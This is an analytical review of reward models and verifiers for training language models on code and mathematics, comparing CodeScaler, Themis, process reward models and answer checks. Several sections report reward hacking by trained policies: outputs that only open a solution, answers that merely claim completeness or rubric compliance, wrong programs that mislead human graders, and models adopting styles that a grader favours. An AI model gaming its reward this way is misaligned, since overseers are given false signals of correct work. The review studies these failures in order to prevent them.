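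CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead over execution rewards is more surprising, because the tests supplied its labels. Zhu and colleagues credit its graded scores, which can distinguish two programs that both fail. But CodeScaler had already trained on the same starting policy's answers to these problems. It kept a lead of 1.7 and 0.6 points when the policy trained on two other problem sets, and of 1.7 and 2.2 points with the larger policy. The tests for those sets are synthetic and less complete, which puts the execution rewards at a disadvantage. CodeScaler led in all six comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but its earlier training on the problems and the less complete tests may each explain part of the lead.

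### Do strict labels help?

Zhu and colleagues checked whether a chosen program needs to pass every test. They trained a variant of CodeScaler that accepts chosen programs with a pass rate above 0.7, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version as the reward.

| Benchmark | Every test | More than 70% of tests | Advantage of strict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | +0.60 |
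| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | −1.10 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | +4.81 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 | −1.83 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | +0.62 |

The variant trained on strict labels has the higher average only because of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. Without MBPP, the looser variant leads by 26.9% to 26.1%. In best-of-8 selection, the strict variant did better on all four benchmarks, but by less than one point on each. On the 239 CodeContests problems, its lead was about two problems.

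These results don't show that strict labels are better. They also don't directly test AceCoder's rule, which has a higher threshold and a minimum gap. The gap may matter more than the threshold because it keeps nearly correct answers out of the rejected answers.

The evidence that test quality matters is somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of CodeScaler on answers to problems from KodCode, a synthetic set with less reliable tests. They then used each version to train a policy on a third set of problems. The policy trained with the KodCode version scored 0.7 points lower on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 lower on CodeContests and 4.4 lower on CodeForces. However, the type of problem changed along with the tests, and DeepCoder's problems may be more like those in the benchmarks.

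### What the 87.9% ranking accuracy measures

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler scores a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Qwen3-8B-Base generated these programs while training on DeepCoder, and CodeScaler's training pairs came from the same policy and problems. CodeScaler could therefore rank a new policy's answers less accurately.

The measure may also overstate a scorer's ability, because it seems to compare correct and incorrect programs drawn from the whole collection, and the two may be answers to different problems. Many of the correct programs come from easy problems, and many of the incorrect ones come from hard problems. A scorer could therefore gain accuracy by scoring answers to easy problems higher, even if it couldn't rank two answers to the same problem. This wouldn't help in training, because Zhu and colleagues' algorithm compares each answer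 only with others to the same problem.

Within groups of eight answers to one problem, the program that CodeScaler scored highest was correct 79.8% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to CodeScaler without the success rate of a random choice from the same groups.

A better test is to select among programs by unfamiliar authors. Zhu and colleagues had two older models from other families write eight programs for each of the 239 CodeContests problems. Converted from percentages, the numbers of problems solved were:

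| Selection method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no scorer | 44 | 38 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 52 | 47 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 57 | 48 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 60 | 52 |

CodeScaler solved eight and five more problems than the Skywork model it started from. These gains are small, but they suggest that the new pairs taught it something that applies beyond one policy's way of writing. The two models score almost the same on functional correctness in Themis-CodeRewardBench, so the gain doesn't extend to all kinds of code.

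### How Themis separates its criteria

Paul and colleagues trained the Themis reward models in two stages, first on about 110,000 mostly general preferences and then on the code pairs. With p for the instruction that names the criterion and x for the task, the loss is

`loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − λ log π(y_chosen | p, x) + μ (r_chosen + r_rejected)²`.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second also trains the model to write the chosen answer y, which helps it keep the underlying language model's abilities. The third keeps the two scores centred on zero. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, but describes a penalty on large scores. Removing the two extra terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%, and removing the first training stage as well lowered it to 85.1%.

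Paul and colleagues also trained models on the pairs for one criterion at a time to see whether the criteria interfere with each other.

| Code pairs used in training | Functional correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Functional correctness only | 90.3 | 62.3 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 71.1 |

Adding the other four criteria did not make the model worse at judging correctness, which answers one concern about the criteria view. The correctness-only model's low readability score also suggests that models learn different things from the two kinds of pairs. But the readability-only model did better on correctness than on readability, and its readability score was 15 points below the full model's. The readability pairs may be harder, or there may be too few of them for a model to learn readability from them alone.

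Combining the weights of the five single-criterion models gave an overall accuracy of only 77.1%. Paul and colleagues suspect that the models' scores have different scales, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows. A single model that is given the criterion by name avoids this problem.

### Robustness to edited code

Paul and colleagues tested the Skywork V2, CodeScaler and Themis models below on Aletheia's edited programs. These models all build on Qwen3, which makes their results useful to compare. The table gives accuracy on the Python pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

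| Parameters | Skywork V2 | CodeScaler | Themis-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 44.3 | – | 53.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 52.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| 4 billion | 57.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| 8 billion | 57.7 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 14 billion | – | – | 79.3 |
| 32 billion | – | – | 83.0 |

Training on CodeScaler's pairs raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points at every model size. Making the Skywork model larger helped much less. Accuracy also rose in other programming languages, although the pairs contain only Python. At 8 billion parameters, it rose from 56.8% to 73.3% in C++ and from 56.8% to 71.7% in Java. A shortcut based on Python comments or layout would be unlikely to produce gains this large in three languages.

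This is probably the best evidence that test-checked pairs can reduce the influence of misleading presentation. However, CodeScaler's training problems and Aletheia's test problems both come largely from programming contests, and some may overlap. A reward model trained on correct solutions to a problem could identify the right algorithm despite the edits.

Themis-RM was trained on about seven times as many code pairs as CodeScaler but was no more robust at the same model size. However, it covers five criteria, while CodeScaler covers only one. Most of the best Themis model's advantage comes from its larger size of 32 billion parameters.

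Checked pairs don't guarantee that a reward model will work on a new mix of answers. Paul and colleagues had the models rank 40 unedited programs per problem, written by several language models. On Python, AceCodeRM-7B's ranking had a correlation of −0.01 with the test results, compared with 0.44 for CodeScaler-8B. Each had trained on a single model's answers. That may explain AceCodeRM-7B's trouble with a mixture of authors, but other differences between the two, such as the minimum gap or the starting model, must also contribute.

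### Does a passing label balance style?

If working programs also tend to be shorter or have fewer comments, a reward model can still learn a shortcut from perfectly accurate labels.

Changes in the policy's style during training are unlikely to be a major source of shortcuts for CodeScaler. If the policy trained on batches of 128 problems, as in Zhu and colleagues' other runs, the 150 steps they kept covered 19,200 problems from a set of 24,000. Most problems would then have come up no more than once, so both programs in most pairs would come from the same batch of answers and the same stage of training.

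Other style differences could remain, and a simple control would reveal them. Train a classifier to predict the chosen answer from style features alone, such as length, number of comments, average name length and use of blank lines. With s(A) and s(B) for the lists of features of the two answers, it could be a logistic regression:

`P(A is chosen) = σ(w · [s(A) − s(B)])`.

The researcher fits the weights w on some problems and tests the classifier on others. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier found no useful cue in these features. A style shortcut could remove about 3% of the reward model's initial loss at 60% accuracy, 12% at 70%, and more than half at 90%. A reward model can find more complicated cues than a logistic regression, so a result near 50% would rule out only simple shortcuts.

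Zhu and colleagues don't report this control for CodeScaler's pairs, but they did analyze its mistakes. They collected 347 groups in which the highest-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than highest-scoring programs that were correct, and they contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. They also found 166 groups in which the lowest-scoring program was correct. These programs were about half as long as lowest-scoring programs that were wrong.

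One of their examples has a row of white and black balls, written as 0s and 1s. The task is to find how many swaps of neighbouring balls it takes to move all the black balls to the right. This is a condensed version of the correct program.

```python
def min_swaps(balls):
    blacks = swaps = 0
    for ball in balls:
        if ball == "1":
            blacks += 1
        else:
            swaps += blacks
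    return swaps
```

The wrong program works from the other end, so it solves the opposite task, moving the black balls to the left. The comments in this adapted version are reworded.

```python
def min_swaps(balls):
    # Black balls found so far, starting from the right
    blacks_on_right = 0
    # Running total of swaps
    total_swaps = 0
    # Work backwards through the row
    for position in range(len(balls) - 1, -1, -1):
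        if balls[position] == "1":
            # One more black ball on this side
            blacks_on_right += 1
        else:
            # This white ball has to pass them all
            total_swaps += blacks_on_right
    return total_swaps
```

For the row "10", the correct program returns 1 and the wrong one returns 0. CodeScaler scored the original correct program 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53. The wrong program was 2.4 times as long. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in scores corresponds to a 97% preference for the wrong program.

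Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly treats length and keywords as signs of quality. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they compare programs for different problems. Hard problems need longer programs and lead to more wrong ones, so the top-scoring wrong programs would tend to be longer even if CodeScaler ignored length. Comparing right and wrong programs within each problem would remove this effect.

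Even if CodeScaler does prefer longer programs, its training pairs may not be the cause. Estimates from RM-Bench put its style weight at 0.43, compared with 0.48 for the Skywork model it started from, so it may have inherited most of its preference for rich presentation. The style-only classifier would help show whether the pairs reinforced that preference or only failed to remove it. They would have reinforced it if the chosen programs were usually longer, but not if length didn't predict which program was chosen.

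Length isn't purely a matter of style. A correct program may be longer because it handles a case that the wrong one misses. Comments, names and blank lines are less likely to reflect correctness, so a first classifier for this control could use only these, and a second could add length.

The classifier can also help test the finished reward model. The researcher would split new pairs by whether the classifier gets them right, then compare the reward model's accuracy on the two groups. This would give something like Easy and Hard accuracy without any rewritten answers. A large gap would suggest that the reward model relies on the same cues, although the pairs the classifier gets wrong might also contain subtler bugs.

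If the pairs are unbalanced in style, developers can give both programs in a pair the same formatting and remove their comments, or assign comments and naming styles at random so that these features don't predict the label. They can then rerun the tests to check whether the programs' behaviour has changed. There is no equally reliable check for restyled mathematical solutions. For pairs from several generators, as in AceMath, the classifier should also receive the name of the model that wrote each answer.

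## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, so it can miss a fault that affects only rare ones. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all others. The chance of finding such an answer is about 4% among eight samples, but 92% among 512. A policy in training will also write more of these answers each time one earns a high reward. Reward models with similar benchmark results can therefore perform very differently in training, as CodeScaler-8B and the Skywork model it started from did.

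### High rewards for wrong solutions

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to each problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

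In the run with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The scorer is supposed to estimate a solution's chance of success, but by the end it rated solutions that were nearly all wrong as very likely to succeed.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the scorer, because the policy was weak and the problems were hard. If GRPO sampled groups of eight solutions, each with a 3% chance of being correct, 78% of the groups would contain no correct solution. A perfect scorer would give every solution in those groups the same low score, leaving GRPO nothing to reinforce, so accuracy might have stayed low with any scorer. A control run that rewarded correct final answers would have shown how much this policy could improve, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report one.

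### How much of the gain depends on wording

Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether the higher rewards came from better reasoning or from wording that scores well. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, while the trained policy's scored 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after.

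`gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395`

`loss from rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169`

`share of the gain lost = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%`

They attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. But content that earns a higher score isn't necessarily better mathematics, and the policy still solved almost none of the 2024 problems, so most of the 57% is probably undeserved too.

The 43% is also uncertain because the researchers didn't reword the original policy's solutions for comparison. If rewording lowers the score of any solution by c, the share that training added is

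`(0.169 − c) / 0.395`.

In the earlier tests on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered the scores of the larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by 0.02 on average. If c were 0.02, the share would fall to 38%, and if c were 0.05, it would fall to 30%. If rewording instead tidied the weak policy's writing and raised its scores, c would be negative and the share would be above 43%. The double rewrite in *RATE* corrects for this kind of side effect.

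Even 30% is a large effect, given how little rewording changed the scores of ordinary solutions. Selection during training could explain the difference. Small changes in wording may raise some scores and lower others, with the effects largely canceling out across ordinary solutions. Training keeps the phrasings that happened to raise the score, and rewording removes them. A scorer can therefore look insensitive to style on a fixed set of solutions and still reward particular wording in training. The loss from rewording doesn't have to come from a general preference for length, formatting or any other feature that a benchmark varies.

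Tiwari and colleagues also found that an automated search could produce text that greatly raised the smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions. The two 7-billion-parameter scorers were much more resistant.

### A solution with no mathematics in it

The run with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B failed differently. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

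This scorer uses the lowest step score as the overall score, which helps explain the collapse. Later steps can lower the overall score but never raise it, so the policy loses no reward by stopping after an opening sentence that makes no mathematical claim.

*PRPO* (2026) proposes that the training update itself may also cause early stopping. Under some simplifying assumptions, training on step scores alone can lower the probability of all the text leading up to a later position, which makes the policy less likely to reach that position.

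Other ways of combining step scores also have weaknesses. *Stop Summation* (2025) shows that adding up the scores can teach a policy to write preliminary thinking steps and never solve the problem, and recommends taking the minimum instead. In *ScalePRM* (2025), one reward combined the average step score (40%) with an overall verdict (60%), and the number of steps rose along with the reward throughout training. When the researchers removed their rules on answer format, some policies reached a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. These policies attempted the problem and then added a different problem with its solution, and the scorer gave the whole text full credit.

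Checking the final answer blocks several of these tricks. *H²R* (2026) sets the reward to zero whenever the final answer is wrong, regardless of the process score. Without this rule, 34.2% of incorrect responses received a high process score. A response with only an opening sentence and no answer would earn nothing under the rule, but the rule only works when the correct answer is known.

### Stronger policies on easier problems

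Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, better test whether a scorer remains useful in training, because their policies could already solve many of the problems. They built two process reward models from the same language model and the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from human labels for each step, and the other from the probabilities that the language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks placed after the steps. The language model processed about 13 solutions together to make those judgments more reliable.

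When the two scorers each chose among eight solutions from a fixed policy, the chosen solutions were correct 60.0% and 60.1% of the time. The scorers gave very different results when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table gives the trained policies' average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and includes a check on the final answer as a third source of reward.

| Policy | Answer check | Scorer trained with labels | Scorer trained without labels |
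|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed within 50 steps | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 (before collapse) | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed at about step 30 | 48.6 (before collapse) |

The two mathematics policies completed all 532 steps with the unlabelled scorer and showed no signs of reward hacking. They also did better than the same policies trained on the answer check, so training on a learned score alone can improve real accuracy, at least over 532 steps. But the results with the labelled scorer show that collapse isn't limited to weak policies on very hard problems. All the runs used the minimum rule from *Stop Summation*, so that rule doesn't prevent collapse by itself.

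Qwen2.5-7B eventually collapsed with both scorers. It produced empty or nonsensical replies with the labelled scorer, while with the unlabelled one it lasted until about training step 100 and then began ending its replies after a single sensible step. The figures marked "before collapse" come from the last usable saved version, so a developer could get the same results only by noticing the collapse and going back to that version.

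Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unlabelled scorer is more robust. Its advantage could come from the labels it in effect gives the steps or from how they trained it. The best-of-8 results did not indicate that one scorer would fail so much sooner.

### Choosing among hundreds of answers

Best-of-N selection can exploit a faulty score too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with OASST, a general reward model. Accuracy rose with the number of samples to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

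In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. David does 100 pounds and Raymond 200, so the answer is 100. The solution that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long and numbered, but it used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and gave 50 as the answer.

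The remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model may be less reliable. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on the policy's ordinary GSM8K solutions to predict the reward model's internal state. The network's predictions tend to be worse for answers unlike those solutions, so they subtract the prediction error from the score:

`cautious score = r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²`.

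Here r is the reward model's score, T is its internal state at a chosen layer, P is the network's prediction of that state, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty moved the incorrect solution to the laundry problem from first place to 996th.

Larger prediction networks predicted the reward model's internal state more accurately but led to worse selection. The researchers attribute this to the larger networks also predicting unusual answers well. Predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, a standard method for detecting novelty, worked much less well than predicting the reward model's internal state.

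The next table compares selection by the score, the penalty or both. For each, it gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples and the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K, highest | GSM8K, at 512 | MATH-500, highest | MATH-500, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| Penalty | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

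Adding the penalty to the reward model's score prevents most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. However, the penalty alone works almost as well as the combination on GSM8K, and better on MATH-500. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical answers, with the score adding little.

Answer format may account for some of that benefit. The MATH-500 accuracies are surprisingly low, since a smaller model from the same Llama series reached 46.6% in Gadetsky and colleagues' best-of-8 tests. The answer check may have rejected many correct solutions because of their format. Ordinary GSM8K solutions usually end with the answer in the requested form, unlike the wrong laundry solution, so the penalty may favour answers that the check can parse. The penalty could also lower the score of a correct solution that uses an unusual method, which would matter more on hard problems.

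### Answers that claim to be correct

When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to programs, LLM judges accepted more of the wrong ones. A policy can learn by itself to claim that its answers are correct. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge marked answers to science questions using a rubric of weighted criteria for each question. The reward was the fraction of available points that the answer earned.

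The researchers compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. In the first, the policy learned to copy complete answers written by a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. In the second, the policy wrote its own answers, and the larger model, again given the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of answers from the first policy and 1.7% from the second.

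One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from physics, with a minimum distance between particles. In the excerpt from its answer, the first policy wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. The judge gave the answer full marks. The other policy wrote out explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

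The comparison between the two policies is less informative than it looks. The researchers regraded only flagged answers, so almost all of the second policy's answers kept their original scores, and even an overly harsh regrading would barely have changed its average. They also had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, apply similar strict rules to every answer in a held-out set. Under that judge, the two methods scored 0.815 and 0.829 with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Those scores may come from other points in training, but they make the size of the problem uncertain.

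Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy that started by copying wrote plans for an answer more and more often, instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance. The judge gave that answer full marks too. Regrading lowered this policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

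High scores of this kind can also stop further learning. In the first run, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of groups. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so in those groups the rubric score could not train the model to write a real derivation rather than just claim to have one.

These policies answered science questions, so the results don't show how often the same thing happens in code and mathematics. But the judge gave credit for claims about the work instead of the work itself, and any scorer that doesn't run the code or check the answer can make the same mistake.

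### An early study with human graders

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training against an imperfect reward also misleads people. For the programming experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, so the reward was a fixed rule rather than a learned score. They chose this rule to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

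Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Polished style doesn't explain this result, because the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students found these programs hard to follow and relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, correctness improved and the wrong programs misled people far less often.

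Critics who examined the released code later argued that flaws in the setup caused much of the paper's result. Their strongest evidence concerns a separate experiment with questions about long stories. The policy received only a short part of each story and the reward model received none, so the reward model could not check answers against the story. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

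The critics didn't rerun the programming experiment. Its length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in practice and that they limited the information to represent graders with little time. The programming result is therefore still some evidence that training on a few simple tests can produce wrong programs that pass similar checks by people. It is weak evidence about reward models, since the experiment didn't use one.

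In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The fine-tuning documents described a grader that preferred one coding style, such as double quotes, and users or developers who preferred the opposite. On average across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in the run followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than earlier ones. This suggests that a model trained by reinforcement learning can adopt a style because it believes its grader rewards that style.

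## Whether tests and answer checks can replace learned scores

A Python interpreter discards comments before it runs the code, so a confident comment does not affect a test result. The documented summing function fails a test for n = 5 with or without its docstring. The Lean proof checker also ignores comments, and a program that compares final answers ignores the tone of the solution around them. A policy trained against such checks gets no extra reward for sounding careful, which is a good reason to use them wherever the task allows.

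*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a matching rule with an LLM judge on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. The rule accepted no wrong answers, while the judge accepted 168, including one in which the model miscopied the sum it had to compute and ended with empty answer boxes. But the rule rejected 52 right answers, including 0.028672 where the reference answer was the same number written as 448/15625.

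Answer matching is unaffected by tone, but it can reject correct answers because of their notation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer. Policies can adapt to such quirks. In one experiment, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the check rejected answers in English.

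*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, counts a task as valid if every solution that follows the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Many checks fall short of that standard, and the effect on training depends on how. Suppose a check accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones. A wrong answer then earns α on average and a right one earns 1 − β, so the average advantage of being right is

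`J = 1 − α − β`.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.15, J is 0.8. The reward is noisier than a perfect check's, but right answers still earn more on average. Policies can often learn with a much smaller J if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

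Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce the pattern. In another study in the survey, a deliberately flawed check gave credit to wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound check.

### Wrong programs that pass and right ones that fail

Weak tests reward the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much this harms training. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from a separate set of about 105 per exercise.

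The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new exercises the two policies finished only 0.2 points apart. Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. These wrong programs didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so the policy was being rewarded for existing mistakes without learning to make more of them. The experiment used a small model and 400 steps, so it doesn't show whether a stronger policy would do the same.

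Tests from real projects reject some correct solutions and accept some wrong ones. In SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub, a policy reads a bug report or feature request and changes the project's code. The reward depends on hidden tests taken from the developers' own change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had two language models look for errors in these tests and counted only errors that could be reproduced by running code. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable solution. One such test called a private function that the request never mentioned.

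They also found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing solutions were wrong. One change to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored one of the user's options. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the solutions marked wrong, and one agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12. At those rates of agreement, 17% to 21% of the passing solutions would be wrong, although another 37.3% were undetermined and some of those may be wrong too.

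Carefully built tests do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 contest-program repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference repair, and found that only four were wrong. Contest organisers design tests to catch faulty solutions, while project developers usually write theirs to confirm that one particular change works.

When Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected good solutions, a 9-billion-parameter policy trained on the corrected set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong solutions made no detectable difference. That result agrees with the MBPP experiment, but it doesn't show that accepting wrong solutions is harmless, because three quarters of them still passed.

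A more capable agent may also find errors that these policies couldn't exploit. Before the release of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a leading model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

### Good tests are scarce

Even contest problems don't always come with usable tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a collection of 47,100 such problems, of which about 32,500 had a reference program and a simple input and output format. An automatic method generated tests for 26,600 of those 32,500 and failed for the rest. For 6.6% of the 32,500, all the reference programs were wrong.

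Synthetic problems are far more plentiful, but they usually lack a trusted solution to derive tests from. In the CodeScaler study, Zhu and colleagues compared execution rewards on DeepCoder's verified contest problems with those on two synthetic collections, KodCode and rStarCoder. The averages below cover LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces.

| Training problems | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, CodeForces | Qwen3-14B-Base, average | Qwen3-14B-Base, CodeForces |
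|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96 | 5.35 | 31.79 | 8.45 |
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 16.43 | 39.12 | 20.79 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 13.19 | 38.42 | 15.65 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 11.64 | 37.73 | 14.10 |

For the smaller policy, KodCode gave 71% of DeepCoder's improvement, so imperfect synthetic tests are still useful. For the larger policy, the whole difference between the two comes from CodeForces. On the other three benchmarks, KodCode averages 45.6% and DeepCoder 45.2%.

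Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to synthetic tests that miss difficult cases. But the type of problem changed along with the tests, as it did in their experiment on CodeScaler's training data, so it may also have contributed to the gap.

Much other code is hard to test. Paul and colleagues note that Rust, Go and Swift compile whole modules, so most code in those languages is unsuitable for rewards that run a short program by itself. A language model can write missing tests, but developers often validate them against programs that a language model also wrote, as in AceCoder, so mistakes common to the tests and the programs go undetected. Learned scorers such as CodeScaler score code without running it, but the quality of their training labels still depends on tests.

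### Right answers from invalid steps

An answer check would give full credit to a model that cancelled the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, because the answer is correct even though the method is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate one of six ways a model can reach a right answer by invalid reasoning. A model may also declare a general rule after testing a few cases, or assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral. In what the paper calls a miracle step, a solution that is making no progress suddenly states the right result.

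*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often right answers rest on unsound reasoning. The researchers, a different group from the one behind DeepSeek's report, collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, with official solutions for reference. Three different experts reviewed each judgment in turn.

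The final answer was right for 117 problems (80.1%), but only 58 of those answers (39.7% of all problems) were supported by sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad had sound reasoning.

An answer check would have accepted 59 of the 88 unsound solutions. If the goal is sound reasoning, that makes α 67% and J only 0.33. The standard was strict, because one faulty step made a whole solution unsound. The study didn't include models trained on other rewards for comparison, so it doesn't show that rewarding correct answers caused the faults.

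Mang and colleagues found the same problem in leading models of 2025. They chose 32 questions on which a small model's right answers had all come from invalid reasoning. On those questions, invalid reasoning also produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary questions.

Memorization may explain some of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the small model state an answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults.

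To reward the reasoning as well, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They trained one policy on this score and another on final answers alone. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the answer-trained policy produced at least one right answer with valid reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained policy did so for 62.6%. Rubric training also helped the policy find right answers, not just explain them better. When right answers counted regardless of reasoning, the answer-trained policy solved 57.9% of the problems and the rubric-trained policy solved 83.9%.

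The number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places for small mistakes.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the rubric model and judged the final results, so the gain could partly reflect Gemini's standards. Human checks found that its judgments were reliable and did not favor the rubric-trained policy. The rubric model is less reliable. Among right answers that it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% had invalid reasoning.

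A proof checker such as Lean can close this gap, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If a Lean translation accidentally includes the assumptions that a number is above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows, so Lean accepts a worthless proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

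### Adding a reward or multiplying by correctness

Developers who want correct work that is also tidy or well reasoned can combine a correctness check with a second score, and how they combine the two matters a great deal. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t be 1 for a tidy answer and 0 for an untidy one.

| Answer | Adding: c + t | Multiplying by correctness: c × (1 + t) |
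|---|---|---|
| Right and tidy | 2 | 2 |
| Right and untidy | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and tidy | 1 | 0 |
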